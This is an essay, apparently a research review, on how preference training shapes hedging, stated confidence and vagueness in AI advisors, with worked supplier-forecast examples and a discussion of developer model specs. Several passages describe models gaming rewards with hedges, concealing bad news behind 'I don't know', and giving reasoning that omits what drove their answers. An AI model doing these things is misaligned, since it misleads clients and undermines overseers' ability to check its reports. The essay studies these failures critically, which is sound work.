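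After DPO training on these preferences, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges across three tests. On one of them, the share of its answers containing a hedge rose from 11% to 55%. The count includes words such as "indicating", "slightly" and "relatively", which often express no doubt, so it partly measures writing style.

Preferring hedged descriptions could be reasonable if the hedged claims were more accurate. To test this, Liang and colleagues edited 96 descriptions without changing what they claimed about the image. For example, "It is empty" became "It appears to be empty". Three judge models from 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) all scored the edited versions higher, by an average of 0.17 to 0.20 from initial scores of 2.1 to 2.4. However, the edits also added an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image" and a closing sentence of filler,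 so the higher scores may reflect those additions rather than the hedges.

Other developers have treated this kind of hedging as a way to game the reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write image captions that penalizes using too many uncertain phrases. The limit is higher for longer captions. Each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five cut it by nearly 40%. The penalty depends on the number of hedges and not on whether they were warranted, so an honest description of a blurred photograph could lose reward too.

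### Are timid forecasts a result of safety training?

Some AI forecasters give probabilities too close to 50%. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes a system built on GPT-4 that searched for news and forecast real events. When the human crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system did better than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.246. When the crowd was nearly certain, the system did worse, probably because it rarely gave low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge, but they didn't test this.

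Their own design offers other explanations. They trained one of the system's two models on forecasts that had beaten the crowd's, but threw out any that differed from the crowd's by more than 15 percentage points and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast. They instructed the other model to check whether it was too confident or not confident enough. The final answer was an average of six forecasts, and averaging usually moves a forecast towards the middle. If several advisors each say 80% for partly different reasons, their combined evidence may justify 90%, but their average is still 80%.

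*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same hedging in a later system from the investment firm Bridgewater. The models might forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. Even when an outcome was certain, they often stopped at 95%, with reasoning such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". The researchers say the bias probably comes from RLHF, but they didn't test this either.

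Platt scaling corrected the AI system's timid forecasts by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, or about 1.73. This turns a forecast of 60% into 67% and one of 85% into 95%. Applying it to the average of ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. But the same comparison included human superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, and their best multiplier was 1.72. Since people who had no RLHF needed about as much sharpening, the need for a multiplier of √3 isn't evidence that RLHF caused the timidity. The AI system's best multiplier was higher, at 2.27, so its additional timidity still needs an explanation.

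A better test would compare the same model before and after the later stages of training. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) did this for 11 open models, though it measured a different bias. It asked each model for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so a positive score means that the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. The paper calls this optimism, but a model that says 80% for success and 20% for failure scores zero even if the true chance of success is 60%.

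The later training lowered this score in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before that training, so their figures are less reliable. The score can't show whether forecasts moved towards 50%, but these results do show that training after pretraining can distort probabilities in opposite directions in different model families. "Safety training" is therefore too broad an explanation for timid forecasts.

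### Do the findings fit together?

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the kinds of hedge are separated.

| Kind of hedge | Effect of preference-based training | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open doubt ("I'm not sure, but…") | Lower reward, less doubt in trained models | The reward models tested are public ones |
| Low stated confidence | Lower reward, higher numbers in trained models | Few matched tests before and after training |
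| Vagueness | Higher reward than people's choices justify | No test of the models trained on it |
| "Appears to be" in image descriptions | Higher scores, more hedges after DPO | AI raters only, mixed with other edits |
| Timid probabilities | Unclear | Averaging and other design choices may be the cause |

The findings still conflict on one point, because the explicit hedge "appears to be" seems to raise the score while "I'm not entirely sure" lowers it. The wording might matter, since the first phrase describes the image and the second draws attention to the advisor's own ignorance. Human audiences similarly accept a probability but dislike an advisor who sounds unsure. The task might matter too. A judge looking for made-up objects in a description has a reason to treat qualified claims leniently, whereas a reward model comparing trivia answers may not. None of these studies tested both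 phrases with the same judges on both tasks, which would help to separate these explanations.

The evidence on 2026 models is less complete. The judges in Liang and colleagues' editing test were recent, and the reward models in Fein and colleagues' study were among the best public ones, but outside researchers can't test the leading companies' own reward models. Released models also vary widely in their behaviour. GPT-5-mini, for instance, declined to answer 63% of the obscure factual questions described earlier, so its training clearly hadn't stopped it from expressing doubt.

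Stated confidence remains unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a case study from October 2026, tested six frontier models on a task about the age of a text's author. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a stated "90%" was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. The study used one unusual task, and the models' training methods differed in many ways, so the result can't show what preference training contributed.

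### Repairing the reward model

One approach is to remove the bias from a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They gave the reward model pairs of identical answers, with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and recorded its internal activity for each.
2. They took the average difference between the two sets of recordings, which is a direction in the space of possible activity that stands for hedging.
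3. They subtracted the part of the activity that lies along this direction before the reward model computed its score.

After the repair, all five reward models more often scored hedged wrong answers above direct wrong ones, and they were better at recognising correct answers that included a hedge. They favoured direct answers on questions where they could already tell right from wrong, and hedged answers where they couldn't. Their performance on a general benchmark didn't fall significantly. The method worked less well on other biases, such as favouring flattery, that don't correspond to a single direction.

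Corrections to reward models can also go too far. Developers had curated the training data of several newer reward models to remove a bias toward long answers. Fein and colleagues found that some of these models scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Correcting too strongly for a bias against expressed doubt could likewise produce a reward model that teaches an advisor to hedge when it has no reason to.

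Leng and colleagues found two ways to correct how reward models score stated confidence. The first trains the reward model further on replies with random confidence numbers attached, so that it gives preferred replies higher scores when the number is high and rejected replies higher scores when the number is low. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, this lowered calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary preference training.

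The second method adjusts each reward during training without changing the reward model. It removes the confidence number from the reply, scores the rest, and compares that score with a running average of recent ones. If the reply scores *g* above the average and the model stated a confidence of *c* between 0 and 1, the adjustment is 2*g*(*c* − 0.5). High confidence therefore raises the reward when the reply is better than average and lowers it when the reply is worse.

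This adjustment also reduced calibration error in the experiments, but it isn't a proper score. If a reply has a 70% chance of scoring 1 point above the average and a 30% chance of scoring 1 point below it, the expected adjustment is 0.8(*c* − 0.5), which is 0.16 for an honest 70% and 0.40 for a claim of certainty. Like the linear score described earlier, it favours the extremes. Both repairs also tie confidence to the raters' approval, so the model still gains by being sure of a wrong answer if raters like it.

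### Repairing the comparisons

Developers can instead change the reward model's training data. To counter vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons in which neither reply was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected reply vaguer, and kept the original preferred reply as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these altered pairs and ordinary ones. The reward models' disagreement with human raters about vagueness fell by 22.8%, with almost no change in overall quality. On flattery, where the reward models had already been less biased than people, the same method raised disagreement from 40.6% to 44.4%.

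The preference pairs train the reward model to penalise vague answers, but not to judge how specific an answer the advisor's knowledge supports. An advisor that doesn't know a delivery date could therefore invent one. Training on these pairs is safer if the reward model also scores a plain "I don't know" above a specific but wrong answer.

Liang and colleagues replaced the AI judge's labels with ones based on how much of the internal activity associated with a reply's content was also present when the model processed the image. Preferred and rejected replies then contained almost the same number of hedges (3,032 and 2,977). On one test, 43.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers mentioned an object that wasn't in the image after training on the AI judge's labels, compared with 18.7% after training on the new ones. On another test, the new labels also led it to mention fewer of the objects that were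 there (48% instead of 54%). No comparable method exists for advice about the future, because there is no image to check it against.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' remedy requires no training. Models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own, so a user can present the model's answer as the user's and ask how likely it is to be right. This reduced overconfidence in all six models, but users would have to know to do it, and it doesn't change how the model words its first reply.

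### Rewarding the listener's decision

A rater's opinion of an answer is only a stand-in for how much the answer helps. Two training methods, LACIE and Band and colleagues' linguistic calibration, instead reward a model based on what a listener decides after reading its answer.

The supplier example shows how such a reward treats different hedges. Backup costs $2,000 and a late delivery costs $5,000, so the firm should buy backup when the chance of on-time delivery is below 60%. Suppose the firm skips backup if the advisor says "yes", and applies the 60% threshold if the advisor gives a probability. If the advisor says only "it could go either way", the firm relies on the supplier's long-run on-time rate of 70% and skips backup.

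| Reply | Firm's expected cost if the belief is 55% | Firm's expected cost if the belief is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | $2,250 | $1,500 |
| The honest number | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| "50%" | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| "It could go either way" | $2,250 | $1,500 |

An advisor rewarded for keeping these costs low gains $250 by honestly saying "55%" and loses $500 by saying "50%" when it believes 70%. The vague reply does no better than a "yes". How confident the advisor sounds affects its reward only if it changes what the firm does.

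With a single firm, though, the advisor does as well by saying "50%" as by honestly saying "55%". As with answer thresholds, it has a reason to report the exact number only if the cutoff varies, for example because developers randomly draw clients with different costs.

Developers also need a record of what happened to each delivery, which ordinary preference data doesn't include, and a listener to interpret the advice. Using people as listeners for every training example would be slow, but a simulated listener may interpret "probably" differently from the advisor's real clients. The advisor would then learn to hedge in a way that helps the simulated listener but misleads those clients.

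## When is a hedge honest, and when does it avoid accountability?

A hedge is honest when it matches the advisor's actual doubt, and it avoids accountability when the advisor chooses wording that no evidence could count against. The same phrase can do either, so judging a hedge requires looking at the advisor's belief, what happens afterward, the client's decision and the advisor's stake in escaping blame.

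All hedges reduce what an advisor has to answer for. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) asks what a flat statement commits a speaker to, how a hedge weakens that commitment, and whether a hedged statement is still an assertion. On a widely held view, a flat statement presents the speaker as knowing it is true. This explains why "The parts will arrive on time, but I don't know that they will" sounds contradictory, while "I think they'll arrive on time, but I don't know" sounds fine. A client can respond to the flat statement by asking "How do you know?" After "I think", the fair question is "Why do you think so?", which the advisor still has to answer.

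Four tests help to show how much accountability is left.

1. **Does the hedge match the advisor's belief?** This is Murphy and Epstein's standard, that forecasters should report what they expect.
2. **Could an outcome count against it?** Tetlock and Gardner argue in *Superforecasting* (2015) that nobody can score a forecast that says something "could" happen without giving a probability or a deadline.
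3. **Does it help the person decide?** Wilks's condition, described earlier, is that forecasts have value only if some of them change a decision.
4. **Would it stay the same if blame fell elsewhere?** This question comes from research on accountability by Tetlock and colleagues.

| Hedge | Matches the belief? | Could an outcome count against it? | Helps the decision? | Same if blame fell elsewhere? |
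|---|---|---|---|---|
| "70%", sincerely meant | Yes | Yes, over many forecasts | Yes | Yes |
| "It could happen" | Fits almost any belief | No | Rarely | Often not |
| The same medical disclaimer on every answer | Doesn't depend on the belief | No | Rarely | Probably not |
| "Experts disagree" on a moral question | Leaves out the advisor's own view | Only if experts in fact agree | Partly, if it gives their reasons | Depends on the motive |
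| Silence from an advisor that knows | Withholds the belief | No | No | Only if there is another reason for silence |

### Does the wording match the belief?

Nobody can observe a language model's belief directly, but researchers can estimate it from the model's internal activity or from how consistently it answers.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used the first approach. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether its forecast would be right. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about future events, and they also tested two general models. In the table, "ranking" is how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance.

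| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 76% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 67% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 69% | 78% |

Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence was close to accurate below 50% and too high above it. Answers it gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and answers it gave with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. A client who heard "75%" was therefore getting an answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

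The first row doesn't establish that the model had a more accurate estimate than the one it stated. The probe was trained on thousands of forecasts marked right or wrong, so it could have learned how often the model errs. The stated numbers had no such correction, yet they ranked answers as well as the probe did. Someone with the same records could have removed much of the error by adjusting the stated numbers, for example by reading "93%" as 70%. In a separate test on competition mathematics, after this kind of adjustment, one model's stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

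The results for GLM-4.5-Air are stronger evidence of unreported information, because its probe was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. That advantage remained when Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the written reasoning had revealed a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the remaining advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most advisors hedge in words, which are harder to check. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed for a model using "perhaps" consistently but differently from people. For each sentence a model wrote, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the model's confidence as the share that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged this figure over all the sentences containing a given phrase, for 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

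Within one set of questions, a phrase's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with an error of 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. When the researchers applied averages from one set to another, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5 it rose from 11 points to 26, so a client who learned what its "probably" meant in one subject could badly misjudge its confidence in another.

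The phrases also differed little in the confidence they stood for. Most models seemed to rank them in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.86 to 0.39. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking. For most of the models, then, readers can take a hedge as a sign of some doubt, but they learn little more from whether the model chose "probably" or "possibly".

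Consistency is an imperfect measure of belief, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. The researchers also told the models to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence, which may have made their wording less natural. But these results suggest that even when a model isn't trying to avoid accountability, its hedges can fail the first test because it has no stable vocabulary for its doubt.

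### Could an outcome count against it?

A single late delivery can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, because the advisor can point to the other 30%. Saying "70%" is therefore safe when nobody keeps records, and the advisor can be held accountable only over a series of forecasts. Suppose the advisor gives each of 20 orders a 70% chance of arriving on time, and only seven do. If the forecasts were right and the orders independent, a result that bad would occur about once in 800 such series. Even a series can't test "It could happen", because that forecast is compatible with all 20 orders arriving on time and with none.

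Vague wording can also hide disagreement among advisors. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had agreed to the phrase, but when he asked them what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Whether or not an attack came, some of them could have said they had expected that outcome.

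US intelligence agencies now attach ranges to their words, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". A defined word passes the second test, since a series of outcomes could show that "likely" events happened too rarely, but it still loses information. Suppose the advisor puts the chance that the parts will be on time at 56% and says "likely". The firm, which buys backup if the chance is below 60%, takes the middle of the range, 67.5%, and skips backup. Its expected loss from lateness is 0.44 × $5,000 = $2,200, which is $200 more than backup costs. The second firm, with its cutoff of 80%, loses nothing, because buying backup is the right choice for it anywhere in the range.

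In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are made less precise. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into categories like those that common verbal expressions imply, then scored them again. Accuracy fell consistently, even with the categories recommended for intelligence analysts. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, which makes sense because their forecasts had the most detail to lose.

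Rounding the forecasts hurt their scores, which counters a common defence of vague words in foreign policy, that precise numbers would be arbitrary. If the difference between 60% and 70% had been noise, removing it would not have hurt the scores. But the forecasters had practised giving numbers and received scores, so the result shows what people can achieve under those conditions. An analyst who has never kept score might lose less by rounding, because the extra digits would carry less information.

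### Does it help the person decide?

A medical disclaimer that appears on every answer is like the forecaster who gives every order a 70% chance. Because the wording never varies, it can't help someone tell a harmless symptom from a dangerous one. A first-time user may learn something useful about the product from it, but by the tenth answer they learn nothing new.

Medical disclaimers have become rare in AI answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. For the questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 0.97% for models from 2025. For the images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

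The researchers see this as a loss of protection, since the models still make mistakes and people may take their answers for professional advice. That worry is reasonable for users who don't know what they are using. But the study counted statements that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, and didn't count a mere suggestion to see a doctor, so it can't show whether models stopped warning people when a warning was needed. The researchers recommend disclaimers that adapt to the clinical context, which would pass the third test more often than a fixed sentence.

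Two examples in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, show the difference (OpenAI, 2025). In the first, a user reports feeling dizzy on standing up. The approved answer names a sudden drop in blood pressure as the typical cause, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends seeing a doctor if the symptoms are frequent or severe. The Spec rejects a flat diagnosis. In the second, a user asks whether to buy a stock, and the Spec rejects a reply that consists only of "I'm not a licensed financial advisor" and a refusal. The rule asks for a brief disclaimer on such topics, but alongside the help, not in place of it.

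"Experts disagree" is harder to judge, because it is usually true on moral questions but can hide how opinion is divided. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers, about three-quarters leaned towards the view that capital punishment is impermissible, and fewer than one in five leaned the other way. They split nearly evenly on whether it is acceptable to eat meat. "Experts disagree" describes both results. An advisor that knew the figures could report them with the main reasons on each side, which would help the client decide.

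The second test has to work differently for moral questions, because neither a majority of philosophers nor any later event will settle them. An argument can count against a moral claim, and so can a case in which the advisor applies its principle inconsistently. An advisor that gives reasons accepts this scrutiny, but one that says only "experts disagree" avoids it, because it has made a claim only about experts.

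### Would it stay the same if blame fell elsewhere?

Suppose the delivery advisor believes a shipment has a 70% chance of arriving on time. Its contract makes it pay for any confident mistake, so it says "50%". If it would say "70%" under a contract that made the supplier pay instead, it gave the lower number to avoid blame rather than to report its uncertainty about the delivery.

Higher stakes for the client can justify abstaining more often, as the answer thresholds described earlier imply, but they should not change the probability the advisor states. A fair version of the test therefore keeps the client's stakes fixed and changes only who is blamed for errors. A developer could apply it to a model by asking the same question twice, once with a note that the developer will be liable for errors and once with a note that someone else will.

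Experiments show that blame can make people evasive. Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked participants to act as regulators deciding whether to allow a drug that would help many patients but harm some. Participants who expected to have to justify their decision were more inclined to postpone it or pass it to someone else. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of this research, concludes that accountability doesn't always improve thinking. People who know what their audience believes tend to move towards it. They think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to well-informed people whose views they don't know and who care about accuracy and how they reached their judgment.

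Reviewers can hold an advisor accountable for how well it reasoned (process) or for whether it was right (outcomes). Earlier laboratory research mostly favoured process accountability, on the theory that fear of a bad outcome makes people defensive. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues, 2017) tested this over ten months by randomly assigning more than a thousand forecasters to answer for process, outcomes, both or neither. Those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew with time. But process accountability led people to share knowledge that made others more accurate.

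The two bodies of evidence are compatible. The tournament held forecasters accountable for outcomes by scoring them on many numerical forecasts, so one unlucky miss had little effect on the score and they couldn't give vague answers. An official deciding whether to approve a drug may be judged by one memorable failure and has several ways to avoid deciding. Outcome accountability seems to encourage evasion when reviewers judge a few cases by their results and accept vague answers.

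Process accountability has a particular weakness for AI advisors, because the written reasoning may leave out what drove the answer. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the material given to Eternis-Forecaster. This moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A reviewer could not have told from the reasoning in those 107 cases that the missing article mattered.

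The model more often disclosed the influence of false evidence. When the researchers inserted one misleading article, the model adopted the article's claim and cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. The reasoning revealed where the error came from but didn't prevent it. A larger model from the same family stated almost the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned first, and its immediate answer matched its usual reasoned answer on 67% of questions. A long, careful explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model worked out its confidence carefully.

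### Silence from an advisor that knows

An advisor that says nothing can't be wrong, but its silence can still mislead, depending on what the client assumes. A client who knows that the advisor always has information and always reports good news can treat silence as bad news. But if the advisor sometimes has no information, it can conceal bad news by saying "I don't know", because the client can't tell whether that is true. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye analysed this kind of concealment by company managers in 1985.

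Suppose the advisor has information about half of all orders. For those orders, it is equally likely to believe the chance of on-time delivery is 90% or 50%. It reports only the 90% cases. Two-thirds of its silences then come from ignorance, where the chance averages 70%, and one-third come from orders where it believes the chance is 50%. The firm should read silence as a 63% chance, which is just above its cutoff, so it skips backup. On the orders where the advisor believed 50%, skipping backup costs the firm $500 on average.

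An advisor can also have a good reason to stay silent, such as protecting someone's medical records or withholding instructions for a weapon. Such a reason would apply no matter who took the blame. The advisor can still say that it is declining to answer, so that the client can look elsewhere and doesn't mistake the refusal for ignorance.

### What developers ask for

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its model Claude should behave. In it, Anthropic condemns "epistemic cowardice" as a form of dishonesty, using the term for "deliberately vague" answers given "to avoid controversy or to placate people". It also tells Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has, which is nearly identical to the first test. Anthropic presents these "high standards of honesty" as part of being a good agent. A summary page titled *Claude's Constitution* quotes a related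 passage in which Anthropic calls the risks of overcaution "just as real to us" as those of harm or dishonesty.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five underlying values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that, under the new Spec, the model should also avoid saying what it thinks people want to hear. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

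The October revision also addresses the third test. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on people who might regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. The model may raise considerations they have overlooked and help them reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what they will eventually want as their decision. An advisor following this rule would give the firm its 70% estimate, explain what lateness would cost, and let the firm choose.

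Mowshowitz found the revision and its predecessor "philosophically and practically similar", so the examples in the October 2025 version are still a useful guide to OpenAI's approach, even where the wording has changed. That version warned against "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" on questions with no valid opposing view, and said that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda". But it told the model to present the context of contested moral questions, such as euthanasia, without taking a stance.

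Two of its approved examples fail the first test. In one, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply flips an imaginary coin and announces the result, committing to an answer that isn't based on any belief. In the other, a business has told its chatbot to say it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4. The approved reply begins "I'm not sure", although the answer is in the chatbot's instructions, and the user can't tell this from honest uncertainty. OpenAI described this reply as following the chain of command, its ranking of whose instructions take priority, and warned that businesses may break its usage policies if they use the model to mislead people.

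On moral questions, the two companies now ask for similar behaviour. The 2026 Spec, as Constantin describes it, lets the model take a side when asked and otherwise asks it to be objective. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to volunteer opinions on questions where informed people disagree because of their values, and lets it acknowledge that it has a view but decline to share it. It adds that this reticence doesn't excuse false balance where the evidence is clear. Acknowledging a view but withholding it is honest, whereas saying "experts disagree" can suggest that the advisor has no view.

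Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's document relies mainly on rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character. A rule against vague answers is easier to check, but the same sentence can be evasive in one case and accurate in another. A model that follows the rule mechanically might therefore replace vagueness with false precision. A model that relies on judgment can treat the cases differently, but only if its training has given it good judgment.

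Neither document shows how models behave. OpenAI has published tests in which the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Spec and improved in honesty and transparency. That average covers many rules besides those on uncertainty. The company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### The case for vagueness

The best defence of vagueness is that a belief can be imprecise. Suppose one supplier has delivered 700 of its last 1,000 orders on time, and another opened last week. An advisor has good grounds for putting the first supplier's chance of delivering on time at 70%, but the evidence on the second might support any probability from 30% to 80%. If the advisor gave a single number for the new supplier, it would claim more precision than it has, so a vaguer answer would match its belief better and pass the first test.

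Scoring rules offer little help to such an advisor. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no strictly proper score for imprecise probabilities can be a single real number. The difficulty appears in a simple case where developers use the Brier score for single numbers and give an advisor a fixed penalty for reporting "30% to 80%", whether or not the parts arrive.

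- If the penalty is below 0.25, an advisor that believes exactly 50% will claim the range, because an honest "50%" costs 0.25.
- If the penalty is 0.25 or more, an advisor with an imprecise belief never does better by reporting the range than by saying "50%", whatever happens.

Using different penalties for on-time and late deliveries doesn't help. Either some advisor with a precise belief gains by claiming the range, or some single probability always does at least as well as the range. A training reward is also a single number, so training on the Brier score or log loss teaches a model to give a precise probability even when its evidence doesn't support one.

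Seidenfeld and colleagues construct a score with several components, based on the Brier score. It compares forecasts on one component first and uses the others to break ties. The score is strictly proper for forecasters who follow certain decision rules, including one that judges each option by its worst expected result. Imprecise forecasters can therefore be held to account in principle, but standard training methods have no obvious way to use such a score.

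The philosopher Adam Elga goes further in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), arguing that rational beliefs are never imprecise. Suppose someone offers the advisor two bets in a row. The first wins $15 if the parts are on time and loses $10 if they are late, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But the first bet is favourable only if the chance that the parts are on time is above 40%, and the second only if it is below 60%, so an advisor whose belief ranges from 30% to 80% seems free to refuse both and miss the guaranteed profit. Defenders of imprecise belief can answer that a sensible advisor would consider the two bets together, but they then give up the idea that the advisor may judge each bet purely on its own merits.

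Even if imprecise beliefs are reasonable, they justify stating a range, not saying "it could go either way". If the advisor gives each of 100 new suppliers a 30% to 80% chance of delivering its first order on time, and 95 do, the range was wrong. No such result could show that "it could go either way" was wrong, and because reward models score vague answers higher, an advisor has a motive to use the phrase whether or not the evidence is imprecise. Friedman and colleagues' results also give reason not to assume that evidence is too poor for numbers, since their forecasters made useful distinctions about world politics that vague words would have lost.

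A range can help the firm more than a single number. If the firm wants to limit its worst expected cost, it will buy backup for the new supplier, because a 30% chance of on-time delivery would mean an expected loss of $3,500. The firm can also see from the width of the range that calling the new supplier's other customers might change the answer, whereas another reference for the established supplier would hardly matter. The advisor could convey most of this without a range by saying "about 60%, but this supplier has no record, and one late delivery would lower my estimate a lot".
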